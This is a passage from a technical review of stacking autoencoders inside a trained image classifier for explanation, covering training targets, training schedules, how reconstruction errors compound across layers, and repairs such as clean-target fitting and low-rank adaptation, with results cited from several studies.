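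To see what is at stake, suppose that the new site has a single activation. Its clean value is 2, and the earlier autoencoders have reduced it to 1.5. The remaining layers use it as the score for "pedestrian", and the score for "no pedestrian" is zero, so the original network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.881 and the partly autoencoded network 0.818. The new autoencoder could copy what it receives, or it could restore the original value:

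| Reconstruction | Shallow loss, propagated target | Shallow loss, clean target | Deep loss, partly autoencoded reference | Deep loss, original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (copy) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 2 (repair) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.017 | 0 |

With the propagated target and the partly autoencoded reference, the best solution is for the new autoencoder to copy its input perfectly. It learns to reconstruct the signal that reaches it, including any errors from earlier autoencoders, and to preserve the partly autoencoded network's outputs even where they differ from the target network's. Training therefore penalizes each autoencoder only for the errors it adds, but nothing in the training corrects the whole stack towards the target network.

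With the clean target and the original reference, the new autoencoder learns to correct errors introduced by the earlier ones. It is then not strictly an autoencoder, since its output should differ from its input. How much it can correct depends on the kind of error. If the earlier autoencoders always shrink an activation by a quarter, multiplying it by 4/3 restores it. If two photographs have clean values of 1 and 2 but both arrive as 1.5, no function of the propagated input can be right for both. The new autoencoder can then only estimate the clean value from what is typical of the training images. Correcting errors may improve the stack's output, but it makes the concepts harder to interpret. A code channel may exist because the earlier reconstructions had a particular flaw, and the user would mistake it for something the target network detects.

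The propagated target can also go with the original reference, but then the two losses have different minima. In the example, the shallow loss is lowest at 1.5 and the deep loss at 2. If the deep loss dominates, as Harradon and colleagues intend, the autoencoder will repair whatever affects the answer and otherwise stay close to its input. This is probably the most useful combination for an explanation, because it corrects the answers without rewarding repairs that have no effect on them. The reverse combination, a clean target with a partly autoencoded reference, has little use because it would reward both restoring the activations and reproducing the wrong probabilities that the damaged activations gave.

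These choices also depend on whether the earlier autoencoders stay frozen. If they keep training, backpropagation continues from the new autoencoder through the layers before it and adjusts the earlier ones. The propagated target and the partly autoencoded reference are then unsafe because both depend on weights that are still changing. An earlier autoencoder could reduce the new one's losses by producing the same output for every image. The new autoencoder would reconstruct this constant output perfectly, and the two sets of class probabilities would agree, though neither would depend on the image. Only the earlier autoencoder's own losses would discourage this. If the earlier autoencoders are left unfrozen, the target and the reference should therefore come from the original network, whose weights are fixed.

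### Four schedules

Harradon and colleagues did not compare different ways of scheduling the training. The closest measurements come from a different task. Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, convert a network into one with another architecture by replacing its parts step by step. For example, they turn ResNet-18 into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers without convolutional filters. They have no interest in concepts or explanations. But they face the same problem of fitting new parts into a frozen network, and they compare four schedules:

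- **Sequential:** Replace one part at a time, train it, and freeze it before going on to the next.
- **Progressive:** Replace one part at a time, but keep training all the parts replaced so far together with the new one.
- **Independent:** Train every new part separately on clean inputs from the original network, then put them all together.
- **Joint:** Replace all the parts at once and train them together.

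In every schedule, each new part learns to match the original network's activations, which contain no errors from the other new parts. After the conversion, Subramaniam and colleagues train the whole new network on the labelled task. They use the same total number of training steps for every schedule and for a baseline that trains the new architecture on the task without matching activations. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for the image models and perplexity for the language models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

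| Conversion | Original network | Progressive | Joint | Independent | Sequential | No matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to MLP (accuracy, %) | 69.7 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 30.7 | 40.0 |
| DINOv2 to patch-wise MLP (accuracy, %) | 81.0 | 72.6 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 47.2 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 (accuracy, %) | 76.1 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 61.5 | 61.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-2 to recurrent network (perplexity) | 37.5 | 50.6 | 57.7 | 100.9 | 121.4 | 119.4 |
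| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 small (perplexity) | 22.1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.7 | 29.6 | 28.0 |

The progressive schedule did best throughout and the joint schedule came second, though the two were nearly tied for GPT-2 Large. The sequential schedule came last in four of the five conversions, and in all five it did worse than no matching at all. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors. When a part is frozen while still misaligned, it passes a distorted input to the next part, and later stages cannot correct the frozen part. The independent schedule avoids this during training, but once its parts are put together, they receive inputs they were not trained on.

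This is a problem for the 2018 method if its autoencoders are added sequentially, which is the most natural reading. But the penalty should be smaller there, for several reasons. Converting ResNet-18 to an MLP replaces every convolution, so each distorted output goes straight into another replacement. A stack of three or four autoencoders leaves most of the target network in place, and each autoencoder has a much easier task than imitating a convolution with fully connected layers. The deep loss should also limit the damage at the output.

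The similarity measure also differs. For the results in the table, Subramaniam and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of a matrix $A$ hold a layer's activations for a batch of images, CKA is based on $AA^\top$, which contains one number for each pair of images. Multiplying $A$ by a rotation matrix $R$ doesn't change this, since $(AR)(AR)^\top = AA^\top$. A new part can therefore get a perfect score even if its output is a rotated version of the original activations. A rotated output would be useless from an inserted autoencoder, because the next frozen layer needs every channel in its original place. Rotation probably also hurt the results of the independent schedule, where each part learns from unrotated inputs and may later receive rotated ones. Independently trained autoencoders that match the activations themselves would not have this problem.

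Subramaniam and colleagues also tried training each stage of the progressive schedule to match the original network's output instead of its internal activations, which resembles a deep loss with the original reference. When the original network had been trained, this worked about as well as CKA, except in converting GPT-2 to a recurrent network, where matching internal activations worked much better. In ResNet-18 and DINOv2, they also tested replacing layers from deepest to shallowest, which was slightly worse than the usual order but still far better than no matching. Under the progressive schedule, the deeper parts can keep adapting as their inputs change, so the order matters less than it would for frozen autoencoders.

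ResNets also pose a practical problem because they use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using averages stored during training. New parts shift these averages. Subramaniam and colleagues kept the stored values fixed during the replacement and recalculated them afterwards, because recalculating them during the matching made the final network worse. A stack of autoencoders cannot use recalculated averages if the target network is to stay exactly as it was, so it would have to work with the old ones.

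The progressive schedule has a drawback for explanation that accuracy does not measure. The concepts at the shallowest site keep changing until the last autoencoder has finished training, so naming them earlier is not useful. They also come to depend on what the deeper autoencoders can use, so a channel that responded to vertical edges after the first stage might respond to something else after the fourth, although the target network is the same. The sequential schedule keeps the earlier concepts fixed, and each error can still be traced to the autoencoder that made it. The comparison measured only accuracy and perplexity, so it is unknown which schedule gives better explanations.

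### Training on a moving signal

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a different difficulty that propagated inputs cause when the parts train at the same time. They train a pair of sparse autoencoders on a language model, one at the input and one at the output of an MLP, the block of two fully connected layers inside each transformer layer. To encourage each output feature to depend on only a few input features, they add a loss term that penalises the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features.

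In Farnik and colleagues' original design, which resembled a stack, the output autoencoder learned to reconstruct $f(\hat x)$, where $f$ is the MLP and $\hat x$ is the input autoencoder's reconstruction of the MLP's input $x$. Training was unstable because the output autoencoder's training data changed whenever the input autoencoder changed. At the start, the input autoencoder could not yet produce anything meaningful, so the output autoencoder had nothing meaningful to learn from. This in turn destabilised the input autoencoder through the Jacobian term. Farnik and colleagues solved the problem by computing the MLP's output from the original input, so that the output autoencoder learned to reconstruct $f(x)$. They also consider this more faithful to the model, since both autoencoders now learn from unmodified activations. They do not give figures for the instability.

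Sequential training avoids the problem and still uses propagated inputs. Each autoencoder finishes training before the next one starts, so the next one receives a meaningful signal from its first batch, and the signal for a given image never changes. The progressive schedule is an intermediate case because the earlier autoencoders keep changing but are already trained when a new one joins them. The joint schedule has the problem in full. Subramaniam and colleagues likewise note that joint training is harder because the later parts must adapt to rapidly changing early parts.

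Yet joint training came second in their comparison, so a changing input cannot by itself make training fail. Joint training probably worked because the targets stayed fixed. Each new part had to match the original network's activations, whatever its input was at the time. In Farnik and colleagues' original design, $f(\hat x)$ was both the input and the target of the output autoencoder, so both changed together. This is another reason to use clean targets when all the autoencoders in a stack train at once.

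Switching to clean inputs, as Farnik and colleagues did, would be a poor solution for the 2018 method. It makes training easier, but the autoencoders then learn from inputs they will not receive once they are all in place. If the original network keeps running alongside them to supply clean inputs after training, the codes no longer form a chain.

### When the training and test conditions differ

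Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured how much this mismatch can matter. They trained a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, then replaced the MLPs in all four layers with transcoders. A *transcoder* is a sparse model that learns to reproduce the output of a component from its input, whereas an autoencoder reproduces the input itself. With several transcoders in place, each can receive one of two inputs, and Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested them under three protocols:

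- **Clean-input:** All four transcoders are active, but each receives the activations that the original model computes.
- **Error-propagating:** All four are active, and each receives a signal that contains the errors of the earlier ones.
- **Single-layer:** Only one transcoder is active at a time, and the rest of the model is unchanged.

A transcoder that reproduced its MLP exactly would do equally well under all three. The training loss was the KL divergence at the model's output, as in the deep loss of the 2018 method. Each transcoder could use an average of 8, 16 or 32 active features per token. The damage in the table is the increase in cross-entropy loss over the unmodified model's 2.71. Where the table gives a single number, it is the best result.

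| Training protocol | Damage under the same protocol | Damage under a different protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean-input) |
| Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four inserted) |

The transcoders trained on clean inputs did well on their own, but the loss more than doubled when they received each other's errors. Those trained with error propagation did badly when Bushnaq and colleagues gave them the original activations instead. If these transcoders had learned what the MLPs compute, cleaner inputs should have helped. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that they had learned a joint strategy in which the later transcoders compensate for the systematic errors of the earlier ones. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several layers, showed the same pattern.

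The single-layer results suggest that the choice of input is only part of the explanation. The single-layer transcoders also trained on clean inputs, yet inserting all four together caused much less damage than the 2.9 to 3.5 seen under the clean-input protocol. The transcoders in that protocol shared a single loss at the output, which can be low even when individual transcoders don't match their MLPs, as long as the errors of all four cancel by the end. Transcoders trained separately can't learn to cancel each other's errors.

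Bushnaq and colleagues compare these results with their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition. It splits each of the model's weight matrices into many simple matrices that add up to the original, apart from a small remainder, and keeps only those that matter for a given input. The damage was between about 0.32 and 0.42 under all three protocols. The best transcoders did better under the protocol they had trained with, which Bushnaq and colleagues think is because their own method has to be faithful to the model's computation. They attribute their method's similar results across protocols partly to its running part of the model's own computation instead of a substitute. Their training also removes many different combinations of the simple matrices, which covers situations similar to both clean and propagated inputs.

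A stack of autoencoders could fail in the same way. An autoencoder trained on propagated inputs with the original reference gets a lower loss if it undoes the errors of the earlier ones, and may then depend on those errors. The effect might be weaker than in the transcoders because the sequential schedule freezes the earlier autoencoders, so they cannot adapt to the later ones. The shallow loss also gives some protection, despite its low weight.

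A simple test, requiring no further training, would be to remove all the autoencoders before a given site in a finished stack and measure the deep loss of the autoencoder at that site on clean inputs. A small change in the loss would suggest that the autoencoder's code describes the target network. If the loss rose sharply, some of its concepts would probably be responses to the errors of the earlier autoencoders. Harradon and colleagues report no such test.

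### Training a second autoencoder on the first one's code

"Stacked" can also mean training one autoencoder directly on another's code, as in greedy pretraining. For example, one can train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations, then train another on its code to look for more general concepts. If one unit in the first code responds to trucks and another to jeeps, a unit in the second code might represent vehicles.

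This kind of stacking repeatedly compresses the same activations at one depth of the target network, whereas in the 2018 method the target network's own layers lie between successive codes. A "vehicle" unit in a code trained on another code reflects a regularity in the first code, while a "vehicle" concept at a deeper insertion site reflects something the target network has computed from the earlier concepts, which is what we need to explain the network.

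Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, prove a limit on what a second autoencoder can preserve when it works directly on a code. Suppose the first code has $n$ units, of which at most $k_1$ are active at once, and its length as a vector is at most $B$. The second code has $m$ units with at most $k_2$ active, where $k_2 < k_1$, and its length is at most $R$. The second decoder cannot magnify the distance between two codes by more than a factor $L_h$. Zhao and colleagues require it to rebuild every possible code of the first kind with an error of at most $B/8$. No encoder and decoder can do this if

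$$\binom{m}{k_2}\left(1+\frac{8RL_h}{B}\right)^{k_2} < \frac{1}{V}\binom{n}{k_1}.$$

The proof is a counting argument. The right-hand side is the size of a collection of first codes, all at least $B/2$ apart. The correction $V$ allows for codes that share almost all their active units, and it equals 1 if $k_1$ is 8 or less. If the second autoencoder can rebuild each code in the collection to within $B/8$, the rebuilt codes are still at least $B/4$ apart. Since the decoder magnifies distances by at most $L_h$, the compressed codes must be at least $B/(4L_h)$ apart. The left-hand side is an upper limit on how many compressed codes can be that far apart.

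Zhao and colleagues use $k_1 = 6$ and $k_2 = 2$ in their experiments. Suppose also that $n$ is 1,000, $m$ is 500 and $RL_h/B$ is 1. The first code then has about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ possible sets of six active units. The second has 124,750 possible pairs of active units, and each pair allows at most 81 distinguishable codes, for a total of at most about ten million. The condition would stop applying only if $RL_h/B$ exceeded roughly 13,000, which would require a decoder that turned tiny differences in the compressed code into large differences in its output.

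The theorem's most important assumption is that the second autoencoder must rebuild every possible sparse code. Real images produce only some of these codes because concepts occur together in regular ways; wheels, for example, often appear with roads and rarely with whales. An autoencoder can exploit these regularities, which are what someone looking for more general concepts hopes to find. Zhao and colleagues state that their analysis gives no guarantees about actual training, so the theorem does not show that stacking an autoencoder on codes must fail in practice.

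Their measurements suggest that stacking an autoencoder on another's code works poorly. They tested it on three models that process both images and text, using four sets of images. Their score measures how similar in meaning the lower-level concepts within each higher-level concept are, with a maximum of 1. Average scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.71 for an autoencoder stacked on a code, and from 0.74 to 0.99 for their own method, which trains the second autoencoder on the first decoder's weights instead of its code. Methods that form tight groups score higher, and duplicate concepts don't lower the score, so it may overstate how well their method works. But even an ordinary clustering algorithm applied to the first decoder's weights scored 0.70 in one of these settings, where stacking on the code scored 0.33.

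The theorem does not apply directly to the 2018 stack, because a deeper autoencoder there only has to rebuild the activations at its own site, not the earlier code. The layers in between may have discarded much of what the earlier code contained. If the deep loss is weighted heavily, the autoencoder can discard even more, as long as the class probabilities stay the same. The two kinds of stacking become more alike as the insertion sites move closer together. If hardly any computation separates two sites and the deeper code is much sparser, the deeper autoencoder has to compress nearly the same information into far fewer active units, which would make a strict shallow loss hard to satisfy.

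## How errors build up from layer to layer, and what reduces them

Every autoencoder in a stack reconstructs its input with a small error. The target network's next layers process the altered activations, and the next autoencoder then adds its own error. This growth of the total deviation, called the *compounding error*, can leave the autoencoded network far from the target network even if every autoencoder looks accurate when tested alone.

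### How far a stack can drift

At site $l$, let $a_l$ be the clean activations, $\tilde a_l$ the propagated input and $\hat a_l$ the reconstruction. Double bars stand for the length of a vector. The total deviation from the target network and the autoencoder's error on the input it receives are

$$e_l=\|\hat a_l-a_l\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon_l=\|\hat a_l-\tilde a_l\|.$$

The target network's layers between two sites, $f_l$, can enlarge or shrink a deviation. Let $L_l$ be the largest factor by which they can multiply the distance between any two inputs. In VGG-16, only the convolutions can make $L_l$ greater than 1, because ReLU and max pooling never move two sets of activations further apart.

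At the shallowest site, the input is clean and $e_1=\varepsilon_1$. At a later site, the path from $\hat a_l$ to $a_l$ by way of $\tilde a_l$ can't be shorter than the direct one, so

$$e_l \le \|\hat a_l-\tilde a_l\|+\|\tilde a_l-a_l\| \le \varepsilon_l+L_l\,e_{l-1}.$$

The last step holds because $\tilde a_l$ and $a_l$ are the outputs of the same layers for two inputs that differ by $e_{l-1}$. This bound suits an autoencoder trained to reproduce its propagated input, because that training makes $\varepsilon_l$ small.

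If the autoencoder learned from clean inputs, training has made a different error small. Write $A_l$ for the whole autoencoder, encoder and decoder together, and let $\varepsilon_l$ now be its error on clean activations, $\|A_l(a_l)-a_l\|$. In the finished stack, the autoencoder receives $\tilde a_l$ instead. If it can stretch a difference by at most $K_l$, then

$$e_l \le \|A_l(\tilde a_l)-A_l(a_l)\|+\|A_l(a_l)-a_l\| \le K_lL_l\,e_{l-1}+\varepsilon_l.$$

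The inherited deviation now also passes through the autoencoder and may grow there. For some sparse autoencoders, $K_l$ has no finite value. If the code keeps only its $k$ largest values, a tiny change in the input can replace one active unit with another and make the output jump.

Suppose a stack has four sites and every autoencoder has an error of 0.1. The bounds on the total deviation are then:

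| Site | $L=0.8$ | $L=1.2$ | $L=1.2$, $K=1.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.220 | 0.256 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.364 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.537 | 0.879 |

The autoencoders are equally accurate in all three columns, but the final bound varies by a factor of three. With $L=0.8$, the bound would stay below 0.5 however many autoencoders we added. With $L=1.2$, it would reach 4.0 after twelve sites, or 37 with the additional factor $K=1.3$.

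Written out in full, the bound for autoencoders trained on propagated inputs is

$$e_n\le\varepsilon_n+L_n\varepsilon_{n-1}+L_nL_{n-1}\varepsilon_{n-2}+\dots$$

With $L=1.2$, the shallowest autoencoder contributes the most at the fourth site, because its error of 0.1 may have grown to 0.173, whereas with $L=0.8$ it contributes the least, at 0.051. The stretch factors therefore determine where a more accurate autoencoder would help most. According to the formula, each autoencoder would need an error of no more than 0.037 to guarantee a deviation of at most 0.2 at the fourth site with $L=1.2$.

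### Why the real drift is usually smaller

The deviation reaches these bounds only if the layers stretch every inherited error as much as they can and every new error points in the same direction as the inherited one, and neither is typical. A layer that doubles one activation and halves another has $L=2$, but it halves any error that affects only the second. Errors in unrelated directions add up more slowly. If the layers stretched every error by 1.2 and the four contributions were at right angles to each other, the deviation at the fourth site would be 0.274 instead of 0.537.

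Some errors, however, go in the same direction at every layer and so accumulate. A sparsity penalty on the size of the code values tends to make reconstructions too small. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the activations at one site by 0.9 also multiplies all later activations by 0.9. Four autoencoders that each shrink their input by a tenth would then leave the activations at only 0.656 of their original size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports similar shrinkage in a large public collection of sparse autoencoders, whose reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations even though these designs are less prone to shrinkage than earlier ones.

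The actual growth is easy to measure by running the target network and the autoencoded network on the same images and dividing $\|\tilde a_l-a_l\|$ by $e_{l-1}$ at each site. This ratio shows how much real errors grow, rather than the most they could grow. A large deviation does not necessarily harm the output, because the deep loss is designed to tolerate errors that the later layers filter out, so it is best to also record the KL divergence at the output after each insertion.

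### Measurements on vision transformers

Harradon and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a network with all its autoencoders in place. The best measurements on image classifiers come from Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* They replaced MLPs with transcoders in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. Its image network is a twelve-layer vision transformer. It divides the image into square patches and computes a vector, or *token*, for each patch, plus a summary token that CLIP uses to classify the image. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLPs process each token separately.

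Chatzoudis and colleagues trained the transcoders on clean inputs, but in the test each transcoder received a signal that already contained the errors of the earlier ones. The table gives percent accuracy for the version of CLIP with 32-pixel patches. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11, and each transcoder had at most 128 active features per token.

| Images | Original | Layers 10–11 replaced | Layers 7–11 | Layers 3–11 | All layers |
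|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.74 | 80.02 | 76.54 | 70.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.48 | 61.10 | 56.16 | 53.89 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.00 | 42.96 | 41.14 | 39.54 |

Replacing the last five layers reduced accuracy by almost nothing, while replacing all twelve reduced it by up to ten percentage points. Cross-layer transcoders gave similar results, with 68.90% accuracy on ImageNet-100 when they replaced all the MLPs.

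Neither the number of replaced layers nor the accuracy of the individual transcoders can explain this pattern alone. On CIFAR-100, the cross-layer transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs almost perfectly in the very early layers and least well around layers 7 to 9. Yet the model's accuracy didn't fall when they replaced layers 7 to 11. It fell to 54.84% when they also replaced layers 3 to 6, and to 51.12% when they replaced layers 0 to 2 as well. Small errors near the input evidently did more damage than larger errors near the output, as one would expect if errors grow from layer to layer.

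But part of the difference comes from the design of the network. CLIP's output is computed from the summary token, so an error in a patch token matters only if attention later carries it to the summary token. No attention follows the last layer's MLP, so errors in the patch tokens at that point are harmless. Errors from an autoencoder near the end of VGG-16 can still affect the result, because its whole output goes to the classifying layers.

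Chatzoudis and colleagues also replaced the MLPs with transcoders for the summary token alone. With all twelve layers replaced, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 80.46%, the same as the original model's. They suggest this is because the summary token draws on cross-layer contributions from many depths, which makes it less sensitive to an error at any one of them. But ordinary transcoders, which have no cross-layer contributions, did just as well. A simpler explanation is that the patch tokens still passed through the original MLPs, so they kept supplying the summary token with nearly correct information. Keeping an intact path alongside the replaced one seems to prevent most of the error from building up. The 2018 method has no such path, because all information has to pass through the codes.

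The accuracy of the individual transcoders still mattered a great deal. Chatzoudis and colleagues tried three rules for choosing the active features and also tested a CLIP model with 16-pixel patches. The next table compares the cross-layer transcoders' error with the accuracy lost on ImageNet-100 when the transcoders replaced every MLP. The error is the share of the variance in the MLP outputs that the transcoders failed to reproduce, averaged over the layers.

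| Patch size | Rule for active features | Variance not reproduced | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | Above a learned threshold | 5.0% | 1.2 |
| 16 pixels | 128 largest positive values | 5.5% | 3.4 |
| 16 pixels | 128 largest magnitudes | 9.2% | 13.6 |
| 32 pixels | Above a learned threshold | 10.2% | 8.8 |
| 32 pixels | 128 largest positive values | 10.1% | 11.5 |
| 32 pixels | 128 largest magnitudes | 15.0% | 20.2 |

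Leaving around 5% of the variance unreproduced was associated with a loss of one to three points, and around 10% with a loss of nine to fourteen. This relationship is only rough, because the two models differ in more than their transcoders, but it suggests that improving each component modestly can greatly improve the whole chain.

A stack of three or four autoencoders should accumulate less error than twelve transcoders, especially if each autoencoder was trained on propagated inputs. But a transcoder replaces only what its MLP adds to the residual stream, while an inserted autoencoder replaces all the activations at its site. These accuracies therefore show that errors do build up, but we can't use them to predict how much they would in the 2018 method.

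### Measurements on larger models

The damage can be far worse in language models. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted several published sparse autoencoders into Llama-3.1-8B at once. The cross-entropy loss was 3.55 nats (the unit for losses with natural logarithms) with three autoencoders and 7.83 nats with seven. The model therefore typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 1 in 35 with three autoencoders and 1 in 2,500 with seven. Chen and colleagues also mention a loss of almost 10 nats with five autoencoders, which they describe as worse than a model that predicts every token from its overall frequency alone. That figure is hard to reconcile with the lower loss for seven.

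Each of these autoencoders replaced the entire residual stream, just as each autoencoder inserted into VGG-16 replaces the entire signal. In that respect they resemble the 2018 stack more closely than transcoders do. But they are much sparser than that stack, with 50 active features per token, and their developers did not train any of them on the others' reconstructions.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) measured how errors compound in FLUX.1 schnell, which generates images from text descriptions. The model starts with random noise and runs the same network four times, removing some of the noise in each of these *denoising steps*. Mazur and colleagues replaced 32 MLPs with transcoders, covering the image MLP and the text MLP in 16 of the network's 57 blocks. Because the network runs four times, errors pass through the replaced blocks four times.

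The original and the altered network each generated images for the same 512 descriptions. Their final latents, the compressed representations that a decoder turns into pictures, had an average cosine similarity of 0.784. The pictures generally kept the same composition, objects and style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. This may be good enough for explaining the overall scene, but an explanation that depends on a small object could be about something that the altered network no longer draws.

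Another test by Mazur and colleagues shows directly how errors grow. They added each transcoder's stored error back to its output, so that only rounding errors remained, and used these corrected transcoders in just one of the four denoising steps. The mean squared difference in the final latents was 0.000079 when they were used in the last step, 0.00054 in the third, 0.0031 in the second and 0.025 in the first. They attribute the trend to amplification by the remaining steps. If the rounding errors were about equally large in every step, the square roots of these values show that each additional step enlarged the deviation by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8. This factor plays the same role as $L$ in the recurrence, but here it covers a full run of the network.

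### Errors with a pattern

How errors accumulate also depends on whether they are random or systematic. Engels and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder's error can be predicted from its input activations. They recorded about 247,000 activation vectors from the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitted a linear map from the activations to the errors on 150,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. Depending on the autoencoder, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the errors. Another linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the errors' squared length.

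Shrinkage alone doesn't explain why the errors are predictable. If every error were a tenth of the activations, the errors would be perfectly predictable, but the predicted errors would also point in the same direction as the activations, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured value was around 0.5. Larger and smaller autoencoders also had large errors on mostly the same tokens, so the errors don't come mainly from chance differences between training runs.

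Engels and colleagues split the error into the part their linear map predicts and the remainder. When they added either part back to the reconstruction before running the rest of the model, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both parts harm the model. New autoencoders trained on the predictable part had slightly lower error and slightly more interpretable features than those trained on the remainder. This suggests that features the original autoencoder failed to learn make up more of the predictable part than of the remainder.

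*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), urges caution in reading these percentages. The score for the error vector averages over the individual activations, which have different variances, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half of the total error is predictable. Even if the missing part is predictable, it may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

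Engels and colleagues also describe a disagreement about how much harm the errors do for their size. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that inserting a reconstruction raised a model's loss more than a random change as large as the reconstruction error. Others later found that this gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activation vectors. A change in a random direction may do unusually little harm because the model makes little use of most directions.

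Systematic errors are the easiest to correct, but uncorrected they are a problem for a stack because they are more likely than other errors to point in the same direction from one site to the next.

### Fitting to the original activations

The simplest repair is to combine the propagated input with the clean target. With squared errors, each new autoencoder then minimises

$$\sum_i\big\|A_\theta(\tilde a_l^{(i)})-a_l^{(i)}\big\|^2,$$

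where $i$ runs over the training images. The quantity inside the bars is the total deviation $e_l$, so training now works directly on the deviation that the recurrence could only bound.

This arrangement has been used in compressing convolutional networks, where an engineer replaces the layers one after another with versions that need less computation. Zhang, Zou, He and Sun used it in 2015 and called it *asymmetric reconstruction* because the replacement layer and the original receive different inputs. One variant of Net-Trim, a 2017 method for removing weights from a trained network, follows the same principle.

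How much such a repair can achieve depends on what went wrong earlier. Suppose an activation has a variance of 1 across the training images. The earlier autoencoders multiply it by 0.8 and add an unpredictable error with a variance of 0.04:

$$\tilde a=0.8a+n.$$

For simplicity, $a$ and $n$ both average zero and are uncorrelated. If the new autoencoder copies its input, the mean squared deviation from the clean activation is $0.2^2+0.04=0.08$. Dividing the input by 0.8 removes the shrinkage but enlarges the unpredictable error, so the deviation is $0.04/0.8^2=0.0625$. The best linear correction multiplies the input by 1.18 and reduces the deviation to 0.059.

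In this example, the fixed distortion accounted for half of the original deviation, but correcting it removed only about a quarter. More training or a larger code wouldn't recover the information lost in $n$. A later site can't recover it either, because it receives only what has passed through the earlier ones. The loss is harmless only if the target network would have discarded the same information.

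Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error of one autoencoder, in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, from the reconstructions of earlier components of the model. A linear fit explained only 6% to 10% of the error. The original activations predict the errors much better, but a later autoencoder in a stack never receives those activations. The result suggests that much of what one autoencoder drops is also missing from the reconstructions of others, though a nonlinear autoencoder might recover more than a linear fit, and a single layer of a language model is weak evidence about convolutional networks.

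A drawback for the explanation is that the decoder starts to fill in lost details with what was common in training. Suppose the first code no longer distinguishes a person's legs from a pair of thin posts. If most such shapes in the training photographs are legs, the next autoencoder will tend to restore leg-like activations for both. This reduces the total deviation and improves the answers on ordinary photographs. On a photograph of two posts, however, the autoencoded network may detect a pedestrian that the target network doesn't, and the list of concepts would then include legs. A low average deviation can hide such cases, so an experimenter should also look at the images with the largest deviations.

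### Adapting the network to its autoencoders

Instead of improving the reconstructions, one can teach the rest of the network to cope with them. Chen and colleagues do this with *low-rank adaptation*, a common method for retraining large models cheaply. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

$$W_0x+ABx.$$

If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it has a million weights. With a rank of 16, $A$ has 16 columns and $B$ has 16 rows, so together they have 32,000 trainable weights. Chen and colleagues freeze the sparse autoencoder too and train only $A$ and $B$ in each adapted layer. Their loss is the KL divergence between the network's outputs with and without the autoencoder, so the deep loss now adjusts the network rather than the autoencoder.

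Training adapters for a single autoencoder inserted into Gemma 2 removed between 30% and 55% of the increase in loss that the insertion had caused. The training used only 15 million tokens, and the adapters had at most 3% as many weights as the model. This method reached a given loss 2 to 20 times faster than training an autoencoder end-to-end, although end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss in one of the two models compared. An adapter in only the layer directly after the autoencoder achieved much of the benefit. Most of the improvement came on tokens where the loss was already low, so the adapters helped less with the autoencoder's worst failures.

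The gains were much larger with several autoencoders. Chen and colleagues inserted them all before training the adapters, so the adapters could learn to handle the combined errors. The table gives the loss in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Autoencoders inserted | Loss without adaptation (nats) | Loss with adaptation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |

With three autoencoders, the adapted model did better than the original model with one. The autoencoders stayed frozen, so their codes must still have contained most of the information needed to predict the next token. The original layers could not use it properly because the reconstructions were unlike their training inputs. Much of the error that built up across layers in this model was therefore correctable distortion rather than lost information.

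However, this repair has a serious drawback for explaining a deployed classifier, because the adapted network is no longer the deployed one. Suppose a deployed pedestrian detector relies on faces, but an autoencoder discards everything about them. The adapted layers could learn to recognise pedestrians by their trousers instead and give almost the same probabilities on the test photographs. The explanation would then list trousers and leave out faces, which would be correct for the adapted network but wrong for the deployed detector. A low deep loss would not reveal this error, because it compares only the outputs.

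The drawback disappears if the owner deploys the adapted network with its autoencoders in place. The explanation would then describe the system in use, and the owner would need to decide whether that system is accurate enough. If the original network has to stay, the correction should be made in the autoencoders. Karvonen's short finetune, for example, adjusts only the sparse autoencoder and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

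### Adding the error back

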